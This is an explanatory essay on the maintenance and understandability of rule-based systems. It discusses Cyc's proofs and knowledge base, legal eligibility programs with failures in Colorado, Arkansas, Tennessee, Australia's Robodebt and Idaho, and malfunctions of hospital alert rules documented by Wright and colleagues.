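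The professors seldom found an error in Cyc's explanations. They mainly complained that the important chemistry was hard to find among trivial steps. A typical comment was "calculations are correct but once again buried". Cyc could automatically translate any step into English, including every step of a long calculation, and some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages. One professor remarked that no question on the exam needed more than half a page of reasoning.

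SRI's team started from the view that users cannot understand a full record of a program's reasoning, so its engineers chose which parts of each proof to display and wrote the English for them by hand. For a question about what happens when solutions of nickel nitrate and sodium hydroxide are mixed, SRI's program displayed an explanation that a chemistry student could check in a minute: the two compounds exchange partners to form nickel hydroxide and sodium nitrate, and the nickel hydroxide settles out as a solid because, according to a table in the textbook, it does not dissolve in water.

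However, Barker and colleagues point out that their program could not check that the English matched the rule. If someone corrected a rule but forgot to update the text, the program would give the right answer with an explanation of the old rule. Maintainers of KADS systems had the same problem when a model and its code no longer matched. Cyc largely avoided it by generating the English from the assertions themselves. The exam showed that developers had to choose between a complete record that few people would read and a short account that someone has to keep accurate by hand.

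Cycorp had only four months, and the professors judged the explanations by the conventions of a school exam. A Cycorp engineer looking for a faulty assertion might prefer the 16 pages. Cycorp later made substantial progress on filtering out trivial steps. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus described Cyc's explanations as "somewhat stilted but readable", though they did not report a test of how well readers understood them.

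### Conclusions that Cyc does not reach

A proof explains an answer that Cyc has already given, but predicting an answer from the assertions is much harder because Cyc does not draw every conclusion that follows from them. Reasoning in a logic as expressive as CycL is extremely slow, so Cyc's developers kept the assertions in CycL but added specialised reasoning modules. Each module handles one kind of problem quickly and may store its own copy of the relevant knowledge. One balances chemical equations. Another, which handles relations such as location, works out in advance everything that contains Austin, so Cyc can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way.

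Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and over 1,100 in 2023. For each problem, it uses the most efficient module that can make progress, then does the same with whatever remains of the problem. It also sets time limits that depend on the application, interrupting modules that overrun and leaving out those that would take too long.

Cyc also had a general theorem prover, which in principle could work on any question when the other modules failed. Lenat reports in a footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. Cycorp quietly turned it off around 2013, and users lost nothing, since it was not producing answers. The timeouts show that a reader who proves on paper that a statement follows from the assertions may still not know whether any module would find it within the time limit. Newell's knowledge-level descriptions had a similar limitation.

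When Cyc does find an answer, it may also find arguments against it. Suppose most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. Cyc then has an argument for each language and prefers Basque, because the rule about Vitoria is more specific. OPS5 used a similar preference to choose between rules. A reader can inspect both of Cyc's arguments, which makes the choice easier to trace. But to predict the answer, the reader would have to find every assertion that bears on Fred's language, in every relevant context.

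Gaps in the knowledge base make prediction harder still. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, visited the project in 1994 to see what Cyc could do. According to Finney's summary of Pratt's report, Cyc had the information that bread is food, but not that bread is not a drink, or that food and drink are normally different things. It could connect a lack of food with hunger and with death by starvation, but not hunger with starvation. It had the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes. Finney had the impression that each answer depended on whether someone had entered that fact.

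Pratt had also prepared a list of questions that he never got to ask. Stoffer (2000) quotes one in *CYC*, a student paper: if Tom is three inches taller than Dick, and Dick is two inches taller than Harry, how much taller is Tom than Harry? These are second-hand accounts of one visit, when Cyc was a small fraction of its later size, and Pratt was testing what Cyc covered rather than whether people could understand it. They still show why reading a sample of assertions is a poor way to predict Cyc's answers. Readers naturally assume that a program that knows bread is food also knows that it is not a drink, because a person almost certainly would.

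### Horses, barns and contradictions

Cycorp's staff had tools that helped them keep the assertions consistent. To find missing knowledge, they studied ordinary texts for places where the writer relied on common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. A staff member would therefore note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then try to make each statement as general as possible before entering it, so "horses have heads" might become "animals have heads".

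One tool helped with this step by guiding people up the hierarchy. If someone wrote that different horses do not share a leg, the tool led them from "horse" to "physical object" and from "leg" to "physical part". They could then enter the more general rule that different physical objects do not share physical parts. Generalizing further could make the rule false, because different objects can share an owner or a price.

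General assertions save Cyc's builders from writing many specific ones. To establish that a moose cannot be a mouse, Cyc uses one rule about the scientific classification of living things: if neither of two groups is a subgroup of the other, assume that they have no members in common. Lenat and Marcus estimate that it would take about a hundred million separate rules to cover the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing.

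But a general rule also makes small mistakes more serious. This one depends on the absence of a link, much as MYCIN's Rule 184 depended on other rules failing to reach a conclusion. If someone added moose to the classification but forgot to put them in the deer family, Cyc would conclude that no moose is a deer. Someone reading Cyc's proof would see a sensible rule and would have to notice the missing link to find the error.

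Another tool warned staff when a new assertion appeared to contradict an existing one. Staff often found that both were true in different contexts, such as different years, and moved each to the right context. This is probably the best available evidence that people could correct Cyc at scale, because the program searched for clashes that no person could have found by reading. Reading 20 million assertions at ten seconds each would take about 28 working years. But the tool could warn only about contradictions that Cyc detected. Staff also could not review everything that a change affected, because Cyc could generate tens of billions of new conclusions in a single step of reasoning.

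Staff also used proofs to improve the program. When Cyc gave correct answers too slowly, they showed its reasoning to human experts and asked how the experts avoided so many steps. The experts' answers often led to a new reasoning module. The proofs were therefore useful to people who knew the subject and worked with Cyc's engineers, although each new module gave later engineers more to learn.

Lenat and Marcus put the total effort at 2,000 person-years. If Cyc has 20 million assertions and a working year is 2,000 hours, that is an average of twelve minutes per assertion, including programming time. They also report that experiments with larger teams usually lowered total productivity, partly because the work became less coherent. A shared logical language was evidently not enough to keep many authors consistent with one another.

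Reusing the assertions was also difficult. Cycorp's knowledge base for Project Halo was about a hundred times the size of the other teams', but the company could not show a measurable advantage from the extra knowledge. By 2004 it had also not shown that it could merge the new chemistry knowledge back into the main Cyc system.

### What outsiders can check

Most of the detailed evidence about Cyc comes from Cycorp. Ernest Davis wrote that, by all reports, newcomers found Cyc hard to use and its internals even harder to inspect. The last extensive description, a 1990 book by Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, covered the system's architecture more than its content. Few researchers outside the company used Cyc, and many turned to simpler resources such as WordNet, a database of word meanings. Davis relied partly on conversations with other researchers rather than a formal study. He also noted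 that Cycorp's customers must have been reasonably satisfied, since they had paid its bills for 30 years.

Davis assumed that nearly all of Cyc's assertions were true because people had written them by hand, but he suspected that these people might have used the same symbol in slightly different senses. Two assertions could then each be true in the sense its author intended, yet together lead to a false conclusion. Clancey had seen the meaning of a goal broaden in this way in MYCIN, which had only a few hundred rules. Davis thought detecting such differences in meaning in Cyc would take very careful analysis.

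Davis also asked how Cycorp tested that a new fact did not damage older abilities, and how much work it would take an outsider to add missing knowledge safely. He proposed having outside experts study a few subjects in detail and having recent computer science graduates try to learn and modify the system. The results would have shown how easily people who had not built Cyc could change it. Without those results, it is unclear how much of the staff's success came from CycL and the tools, and how much from decades of working together.

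Lenat died on 31 August 2023, a month after the date on his paper with Marcus. Cyc's records of where its assertions came from should help the remaining staff, as Davis's notes on MYCIN's rules would have helped a later maintainer. But outsiders have even less to examine than they did in 2016, because OpenCyc is no longer available. As of 2026, the latest release with a public version number was 6.1, from November 2017.

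## Eligibility rules in public benefit systems, 1986–2026

Governments apply benefit law with eligibility systems, programs that take a claimant's data and decide what the claimant is entitled to. Several of these systems made unlawful decisions for months or years, and claimants and their lawyers, rather than the officials in charge, often exposed the errors. This happened even though eligibility systems should be among the easiest large rule bases to understand. Legislators have already written the knowledge down, much of it as conditions and consequences in numbered clauses. The law is also public, so anyone can check a coded rule against the clause behind it, whereas outsiders have little to compare Cyc's assertions with.

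### The British Nationality Act in 500 rules

In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues tested how closely a program could follow the text of a law. In two months in 1983, Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into the logic behind the programming language Prolog. The group estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. Sadri worked without help from a legal expert, whereas drawing knowledge out of experts had been the slow part of building MYCIN and XCON.

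Under section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. The Prolog version has the same conditions in almost the same words. Sergot and colleagues expected this resemblance to make the program easier to trust and maintain. They also argued that a reader could understand each Prolog statement on its own. Like MYCIN, the program could display the reason for a question and the steps that led to an answer.

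Changing the rules was harder than reading them. At first, the rule for section 1(1) established only that a person was a citizen. But section 1(3) covers people who are not citizens under the two earlier subsections, so the program also had to record how and when each person became a citizen. Later the team reached a section that makes children legitimate when their parents marry. Under the Act, a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, so he could legally become a father years after the birth. Every rule that mentioned a parent then needed a date. Once there were hundreds of rules, it was "largely a matter of luck" whether a minor change would be easy or difficult.

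A rule could also resemble the text and still reverse its meaning. Section 1(2) covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom. Unless someone shows otherwise, the law treats such a baby as the child of a qualifying parent, and so as a citizen. Prolog treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. Suppose a programmer writes that the baby is a citizen unless the baby "was not born to a qualifying parent", and leaves Prolog to work out that phrase in its usual way. For a baby whose parents are unknown, the program would reason as follows:

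1. It cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent.
2. It concludes that the baby was not born to one.
3. It therefore does not grant citizenship.

This is the opposite of what the Act is meant to do, and a lawyer could easily read the rule and approve it. The team noticed the problem and changed the program to prompt the user for the negative facts instead. They never intended to put the program into service and tested it on only a limited number of cases, so similar mistakes may have remained.

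### Keeping each rule beside its clause

Six years later such programs were still rare in government offices. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, thought the main obstacle was maintenance. They were working on a program for British Coal, which paid compensation to injured employees. Their estimates for court judgments, new regulations, company policies, medical opinion and other sources add up to as many as 100 changes a year that the program might need.

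Their remedy was to give the rule base the same structure as its sources. They illustrated it with a British pension for people who were over pensionable age on 5 July 1948. One section of the law created the pension, and another set pensionable age at 65 for men and 60 for women. An expert might combine the two into a convenient rule that grants the pension to men born before 5 July 1883 and women born before 5 July 1888.

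That rule is correct and easy to read. Suppose Parliament then raises women's pensionable age to 65. Women born between those two dates lose the pension unless Parliament protects them, but the combined rule would still grant it to them. A maintainer searching for "pensionable age" would not find the combined rule, because it doesn't contain that phrase. If the program has one rule for each section, the maintainer changes the age once and the pension rule uses the new age.

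Bench-Capon and Coenen added that this works only if the meaning of a rule does not depend on the rules around it. They cited conflict resolution as one obstacle, because it prevents anyone from judging a rule, such as rule A in the benefits office example, on its own.

*Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) recommended making changes, where possible, in a readable middle layer between the legal text and the code the computer ran. This avoids the trouble KADS had with separate models, provided nobody edits the code directly. Bench-Capon and Coenen were also developing a tool that used links between the law and the rules. When someone changed a section of the law, the tool put warning triangles on the rules that came from it.

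Other researchers objected that a useful program also needs an expert's interpretation of vague terms, and that adding it would destroy the program's match with the law. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that large offices already write such guidance down for their clerks, so programmers can code it separately in the same way. This is a reasonable answer for an office with good written guidance, but someone then has to keep the law, the guidance and the code in agreement.

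### One food stamp rule from law to code

Citron's *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 law article on automated government decisions, uses an American food stamp rule to show how a law's meaning can get lost when it is translated into code. The law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, which help people with low incomes buy food. It had six exceptions, which referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. In one such chain, half-time students were exempt from the three-month limit, but college students could get food stamps at all only if they met a further condition, such as working 20 hours a week.

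Here is one way the rule could change between the law and the program:

1. *Policy manual.* An official writes for caseworkers that half-time students are exempt from the three-month limit. This is true, and the condition for college students is in another chapter.
2. *Specification.* An analyst turns the manual's sentence into a yes-or-no question: is the claimant a half-time student?
3. *Code.* A programmer writes a rule that continues food stamps if the answer is yes.

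The system now approves food stamps for a college student who works five hours a week, which the law does not allow. The code matches the specification and nobody made a copying error, so a tester has to check the law itself to find the fault.

Citron thought programmers might also be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. They tend to prefer yes-or-no questions, and few of them know benefit law. Errors can also start with officials in local offices, who develop their own practices when the law is unclear. A programmer may then code such a practice as if it were the law. In Massachusetts, computer specialists talked officials out of policies that would have been expensive to automate, so the difficulty of coding a rule can influence which rules a government adopts.

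### Colorado, 2004–2007

Colorado moved its food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits to the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) in September 2004, after a trial of only 20 days in a few counties. Medicaid is the public health insurance scheme for Americans with low incomes. The contractor EDS ran CBMS, while programmers employed by the state maintained its rules in decision tables. Citron went through the notes that accompanied each correction and found errors such as these:

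| What CBMS did | What the law required | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition | February 2005 |
| Refused food stamps to people with a "permanent disability" | Disability was no bar | February 2005 |
| Ignored phone bills when calculating food stamps | Phone charges counted as an expense | April 2005 |
| Gave food stamps to college students who worked too few hours | 20 hours of work a week | July 2005 |
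| Refused Medicaid to a child's relatives because the child had it | No such condition | December 2006 |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug convictions | Allowed only if a court had found misuse of food stamps | February 2007 |
| Applied income and asset limits to women with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits | March 2007 |

Most of these errors are in a single rule, not in how rules interact, and someone with the law at hand could have recognised the rule as wrong. Consistency checkers tend to miss such errors.

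Citron counted more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. That total is less certain than the individual errors. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes the same 900 as rules that had never gone through the public procedure for making regulations, which does not necessarily make them wrong. But a count based on corrections also leaves out any errors that nobody had corrected yet.

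According to Citron, CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. This is consistent with a newspaper report of up to 11,000 errors a month, a rate that would produce 341,000 over 31 months. In 2006 the state auditor found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases. Those figures probably include staff mistakes as well as errors caused by faulty rules.

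Some errors remained long after they were discovered. A Denver newspaper reported the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, but the state corrected it 22 months later. In the meantime, staff entered false data to get the right results. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds.

If a caseworker used a workaround such as understating a cancer patient's income to get her Medicaid, any other rule that tested income would use the false figure, even after someone corrected the cancer rule. This problem did not appear in CBMS's tables. To predict what the system would do, a maintainer needed to know the rules, the workarounds and which of them each caseworker had used.

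CBMS's decisions were also hard to trace because it did not record the facts and law behind each step, although MYCIN had kept an equivalent record 30 years earlier. An official who wanted to explain a refusal had to reconstruct the reasoning.

In an 18-month plan, Colorado later proposed moving calculations that programmers had written in ordinary code "into a modern rules engine", partly to make future changes faster. But many of the later complaints concerned other parts of the system. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) describes staff working through as many as 80 screens for one moderately complex application and copying data between them by hand. A better rule language would not have prevented the problem reported in *Reform the CBMS* (2025), a paper calling for changes: many people lost Medicaid because the system failed to recognise documents they had submitted.

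### Arkansas, 2016–2018

Arkansas officials did not understand even a much smaller set of rules, an algorithm that took up about 20 printed pages. In 2016 the state began using it to decide how many hours of help disabled people would get at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The scheme served about 8,800 people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018). Nurses had previously used their own judgement. Now they entered a person's answers into a computer, and the algorithm used about 60 of them to sort the person into a category with a fixed number of hours.

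Many people lost hours, and their nurses could not tell them why. Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman in the scheme, sued the state. At a hearing in October 2016, her lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to work out her category by hand from her assessment. Fries did so, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the computer had used the wrong calculation. The state agreed to restore her hours.

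The software supplier had installed a version that did not account for diabetes. Fries later reported that this had reduced help for about 19% of people in the scheme, or roughly 1,700 people if that rate applied to all 8,800. Fries did not consider it an error, because the choice between the versions was close and New York used the same version as Arkansas. The supplier accepted that it had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly. That mistake produced incorrect results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

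Because the algorithm was a fixed set of written rules, a person could work through it on paper during a court hearing and compare the result with the computer's. By then the state had been using the software for most of a year, but nobody there had made this comparison. Calo and Citron report that officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find its errors.

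The court cases were decided more on whether the state had given proper notice than on whether the algorithm was good. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for the state on the claim that it lacked clear standards, but for Jacobs on the claim that it had not properly told people about the change. *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) records an injunction in Jacobs's favour. Other disabled people then sued in the state courts, saying that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them. In May 2018 a state judge barred the use of the algorithm until the department adopted it with adequate public notice.

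Better software would not have restored all the lost hours. Fries's algorithm determined how much help one category needed compared with another, but Arkansas chose the number of hours. A state that wants to spend less can cut everyone's hours even if its program has no errors. Some of the strange results came from the assessment questions. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated, and reading the rule about foot problems would not have revealed the mistake.

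### Tennessee, 2019–2024

Tennessee introduced a new eligibility system for TennCare, its Medicaid program, in 2019. Enrollees who had lost coverage sued in 2020. In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, a federal judge in the Middle District of Tennessee ruled on 26 August 2024 that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, disability law and the constitutional right to due process. TennCare covered about 1.5 million people, and the judge found that thousands of families had wrongly lost coverage.

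Some errors affected the whole system, which the consulting firm Deloitte operated, and ended the coverage of disabled people who still qualified. Tennessee Lookout's *Federal court* quotes the judge's finding that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before it fixed the errors. *Case Explainer*, by the National Health Law Program, which helped bring the case, also describes faulty notices from the system and obstacles to the hearings where people could have challenged the system's decisions.

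In its final written argument, TennCare (2024) objected that the plaintiffs wanted it to reinstate hundreds of thousands of people who had not testified, and that they had not connected their claims to any trial evidence that a particular person had been harmed. The court rejected this defence on the main claims, but such evidence is hard for enrollees to produce. Someone who receives an unexplained letter ending their coverage can hardly show which rule was responsible, and the agency and its contractor are much better placed to count how many others the same rule affected.

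### A simple unlawful rule and a secret formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a rule that almost anyone could understand. From 2015, the government compared tax office records of welfare recipients' annual income with the income they had reported every two weeks while claiming benefits. When the figures did not match, it spread the annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment of any benefit that this average did not justify.

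For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Spreading the annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing and correctly reported that. The scheme would then treat part or all of the benefit as a debt.

The Robodebt rule would pass all four tests of understanding, but it was unlawful because entitlement depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. It raised debts against hundreds of thousands of people before the government conceded in court in November 2019 that it was unlawful. Robodebt was therefore a failure of policy and law, and a clearer program would not have made it legal, although the rule's simplicity made the injustice easy to explain.

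In Idaho, by contrast, the public could not see the rule. The state introduced a formula for home-care budgets around 2011, and some people's budgets fell by as much as 42%. The Markup (2020) reports that Idaho refused to reveal the formula, calling it a "trade secret". When people appealed, officials replied that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho recounted an earlier ruling that the state's notices failed to explain the cuts, so people could not challenge them effectively. Idaho had also built the formula on very poor data, most of which it had thrown away.

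Publishing Idaho's formula would have ended the secrecy, but the data would have been just as bad and officials might still not have understood the result. The secrecy is very weak evidence that the formula was hard to understand. Colorado's case is strong evidence that people can write hundreds of readable rules without noticing that many are wrong.

### Why the errors lasted

Caseworkers in Colorado, Texas and California had to approve each decision, but there were still many errors. Citron blames automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Staff who leave the rules to the computer may also stop learning them, which makes them less able to notice the computer's mistakes.

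Sample audits can show that a system makes many errors, but they are likely to miss a faulty rule that affects few people. If a rule gives the wrong answer in one case in a thousand, a random sample of 200 cases has an 18% chance of including at least one of those errors. In a state with 500,000 claimants, that rule would affect 500 people. Colorado therefore had good reason to run a special review of people it had refused Medicaid or removed from the programme from 2006 to 2008, which the Colorado Department of Health Care Policy and Financing describes in *Medicaid Eligibility Quality Control*. However, auditors could not make the state act on their findings. Colorado's auditors criticised late Medicaid decisions every year from 2007 to 2010, and federal reviewers found the same problem in 2011.

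Claimants have the strongest reason to look for errors, but to find them they need to know what the decision was based on. *Reform the CBMS* cites a 2023 audit of Colorado's Medicaid notices, in which more than 85% of the people who lost benefits for failing to provide information had never been told what information the state needed. They could not tell whether the system had lost a document, applied the wrong rule or correctly found something missing.

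Appeals were not much help in Arkansas either. At one point 196 people had appealed against cuts to their home care and nine had won, mostly on procedural grounds with help from De Liban's organisation. The officials who heard the appeals used the same software and had no independent calculation to compare it with, so the low success rate did not show that the algorithm was working well.

Contractors made it harder to tell who was responsible for checking. In Arkansas, one organisation designed the algorithm, a company turned it into software, and the state set the hours and used the results. Each could reasonably assume that another had checked that the software matched the design. States often share suppliers, so the same fault can appear in several of them. EDS built the systems in both Colorado and California. In California, more than 5,000 low-income people reportedly lost Medicaid for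 not renewing it that year, although the law did not require them to.

### Tests, published rules and Catala

A few tests can reveal errors if someone works out the right answers independently. In 2007 auditors ran six food stamp cases through the Texas eligibility system, which got four wrong. Consultants in Colorado recommended retesting all the existing rules whenever programmers changed one, as MYCIN's developers had done with their stored cases.

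The expected answers in a test have to come from the law. If the tester of the student rule takes them from the specification, the expected answer will be that the college student who works five hours a week gets food stamps, and the test will pass even though that answer is legally wrong. A useful set of tests would include a student on each side of the 20-hour limit, with answers from someone who has read the law. Testing also takes time that governments often do not allow. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* criticizes states for often launching systems with known faults or without proper testing.

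Publishing the rules would let more people check them. A lawyer for cancer patients could have found Colorado's income limit in a published table and compared it with federal law in a few minutes. Legal aid organisations know the law and have clients to protect, so they would probably read the parts that mattered to them. It is less likely that anyone would read all the rules. The Arkansas algorithm was hard for a layperson to follow even at 20 pages.

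In Catala, a programming language that French computer scientists and lawyers introduced in 2021, a programmer puts each piece of code directly under the article of law it comes from, and a lawyer reviews the two together to check that they match. The programmer can write a general rule and mark other rules as exceptions to it, as legislation does. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, Catala reports an error, whereas CLIPS would fire the rules in an order the programmer had not chosen.

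Catala would also have kept rules A, B and C from losing the benefits case. Its rules define values, such as the decision on aid, and do not delete items that other rules need. The referral would be a separate value, so a rule about referrals could not stop the program from reaching a decision on aid. When Catala's designers coded France's family benefits, they found an error in the government's official calculator. This is encouraging, but they were specialists working on one part of the law. The method depends on lawyers having time to review the code whenever the law changes.

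Since 2025 researchers have also tried using language models to draft eligibility rules from policy documents. This could save much of the typing, but drafting was already the easier part in 1983, when one student translated most of the Nationality Act in two months. It was harder to notice that a plausible rule would deny citizenship to abandoned babies. A model that drafts code from a policy manual will also omit whatever the manual omits. Its drafts are most useful if they come with links to the law and test cases that a lawyer can check, because otherwise faster drafting only gives reviewers more rules to read.

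### New work rules for Medicaid

American states have had to reprogram their Medicaid systems again in 2026. A federal law passed in July 2025 requires many adults under 65 to show 80 hours a month of work, study or similar activity to get or keep Medicaid. States must generally apply the requirement by 1 January 2027, though the federal government can give a state more time.

The requirement has much the same form as the old food stamp rule. The 80-hour limit is easy to code, but the law exempts several groups, including many parents and people who are medically frail. "Medically frail" is a vague term of the kind that Sergot and colleagues left for a person to judge. A state's system has to find evidence of frailty in medical records or ask the claimant, and it needs a rule for cases where the evidence is missing. If programmers treat missing evidence as proof that no exemption applies,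 they will repeat the mistake in the abandoned baby example, and exempt people will lose their health insurance.

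## Hospital alert rules that failed unnoticed, 2010s–2026

When a hospital computer fails to warn a doctor, neither the doctor nor the patient normally knows that a warning was due. These warnings come from clinical decision support, software that checks the data in a patient's electronic record and advises staff, such as by reminding a doctor to order an overdue test. *Vaccination Schedules Recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* reports that most such systems in use are rule-based.

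MYCIN chained many rules together to reach a diagnosis, but a typical hospital alert is one short rule that works largely on its own. These alerts should therefore have few problems with rule interaction and be among the easiest rules to understand.

### An alert that slowly went quiet

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly makes the thyroid underactive. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston therefore had a rule that if a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the computer should suggest one. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed how this alert failed. (Adam Wright, who led the study, is not the Wright who described PROSE.)

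1. The hospital's record system identified each drug by a number, and the rule looked for amiodarone's number, 40.
2. In November 2009 the number for amiodarone changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.
3. Patients already taking the drug kept the number 40 in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients got the number 7099, which the rule did not recognise.
4. The alert applied only after a year on the drug, so the change had no visible effect until late 2010.
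5. The number of alerts then fell gradually, as some of the earlier patients stopped taking amiodarone and new patients started.
6. In February 2013 Wright was demonstrating the system, and the alert failed to appear for several test patients. Staff corrected the rule the next day.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, the team fitted a linear model to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the period, but the system produced only 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. The number of patients affected was probably much smaller, because the same patient can trigger an alert many times.

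A doctor who read the rule in English in 2012 would have found nothing wrong with it, because its medical content was correct and nobody had edited it. Even a programmer who saw the number 40 would have had to check it against the current drug list to find the fault. A lawyer could find a faulty rule in Colorado's benefit system by comparing it with the law, but comparing this rule with medical guidelines would not have revealed the fault.

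### Three more failures in Boston

The team then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired. An alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one about the patient's sex and one about smoking. Neither condition specified which values to accept, and the system treated such conditions as false, so the rule could not fire. The team estimated that doctors missed about 177,000 alerts over 850 days.

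A reader might well have wondered why a rule about two-year-olds mentioned smoking, but to realise that the rule could never fire, they also had to know how the system handled a condition with no values. The rule's history was even harder to trace. The staff's own log recorded no changes since 2006, and an automatic log did not work properly, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained.

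The other two failures produced too many alerts. In one, programmers tidied the code that processed reminders to make it easier to maintain. The rules stayed the same, but the system began suggesting mammograms and cholesterol tests for a healthy two-month-old boy. It produced about 1.24 million alerts, compared with an expected 381,000, before staff fixed the problem.

The last rule suggested aspirin or a similar drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate service to identify these drugs, so nobody had to maintain a list in the rule itself. After a restart, the service returned an empty list. The rule then classified every patient with the disease as untreated, including those taking aspirin.

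The team surveyed a mailing list of doctors in charge of health information systems to find out whether other hospitals had similar problems. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 reported malfunctions at least once a year. Eighteen named upgrades to the record software as a contributing factor, and 18 named changes to codes or data fields. None was totally confident that their hospital could catch every fault before it reached users. Boston was clearly not an isolated case, but the survey is weak evidence of how common malfunctions are, because people who had encountered them may have been more likely to reply.

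### Causes at 14 sites

In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, Wright, Ai and colleagues later classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites. They found most of the malfunctions through interviews, surveys and records of how often alerts fired.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in building the rule | 14 | An analyst enters 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age |
| Mistake in designing the rule | 11 | An alert for all forms of heparin lists only one form |
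| New code or term | 10 | A new brand of carbamazepine is missing from the rule |
| Defect in the record software | 10 | The software scrambles diagnosis codes when importing rules |
| Move between computer environments | 7 | An untested rule goes live along with tested ones |
| New kind of value | 6 | The system starts storing weights in kilograms instead of pounds |
| Failure of an outside service | 4 | A drug classification service stops working |
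| Message that does not match the rule | 3 | The message gives a narrower reason than the rule uses |
| Rule wrongly switched on or off | 2 | Nobody switches on the reminder for flu vaccination |
| Shared component | 1 | A correction for one rule breaks another |

A careful reader who knew the medical guidelines could have found many of the 25 design and building mistakes. But new codes, software defects, new kinds of value and outside services caused 30 of the malfunctions (44%), and in those cases the rule itself could look correct. When a malfunction came from moving a rule between environments, a reader could find the problem in the rule if the move had corrupted it, but not if the move had exposed differences in settings.

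Outside changes are a major source of malfunctions, but the proportions may differ elsewhere. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial*, published in October 2025, applied the same classification to a single alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert had eight malfunctions, most often caused by mistakes in designing and building it.

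Editing a rule can also have an effect that nobody can explain. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) describes another alert for patients with coronary artery disease, at Oregon Health and Science University. In October 2010 someone added more drugs to the list that suppressed the alert. Judging by the text of the rule, the alert should have fired less often, but from the day of the change it fired at least twice as often. The pharmacy specialists involved did not know why the rate rose or why it later fell again.

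### New drugs and new policies

The carbamazepine rule failed because it listed particular products and nobody added the new one. If a rule lists ingredients instead, it covers new products automatically, but Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* that this approach has its own problem.

One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. The alert's list of these drugs included the ingredient varenicline, which smokers take by mouth. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it joined the list automatically, without anyone editing the rule. The alert then stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray, even if they were taking nothing to help them quit. One of the researchers discovered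 the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray by chance.

A rule that lists products can therefore miss new drugs it should cover, and a rule that lists ingredients can include drugs by mistake. Wright and colleagues recommend considering a restriction on how the patient takes the drug, even if only one form exists so far. This would have prevented the varenicline fault, but rule writers have to think of it before they know what the new product will be.

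An alert can also stop being useful when neither the codes nor the software has changed. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff at the Mayo Clinic in the first half of 2023. One warned that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. Staff began overriding it much more often in April, around the time the clinic ended its COVID-19 requirement that everyone wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the rule's logic and no change to the live system. Al Wahsh and colleagues call this a malfunction because they define the term to include any undesired output. By a narrower definition, the rule still worked, but the working practices around it had changed.

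### User complaints and firing rates

Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions in the American classification. Reviews of how often alerts fired revealed another 17, and comments that users typed when dismissing alerts revealed five more. One doctor wrote "cyclosporine is eye drops!" in response to an alert that called for unnecessary monitoring.

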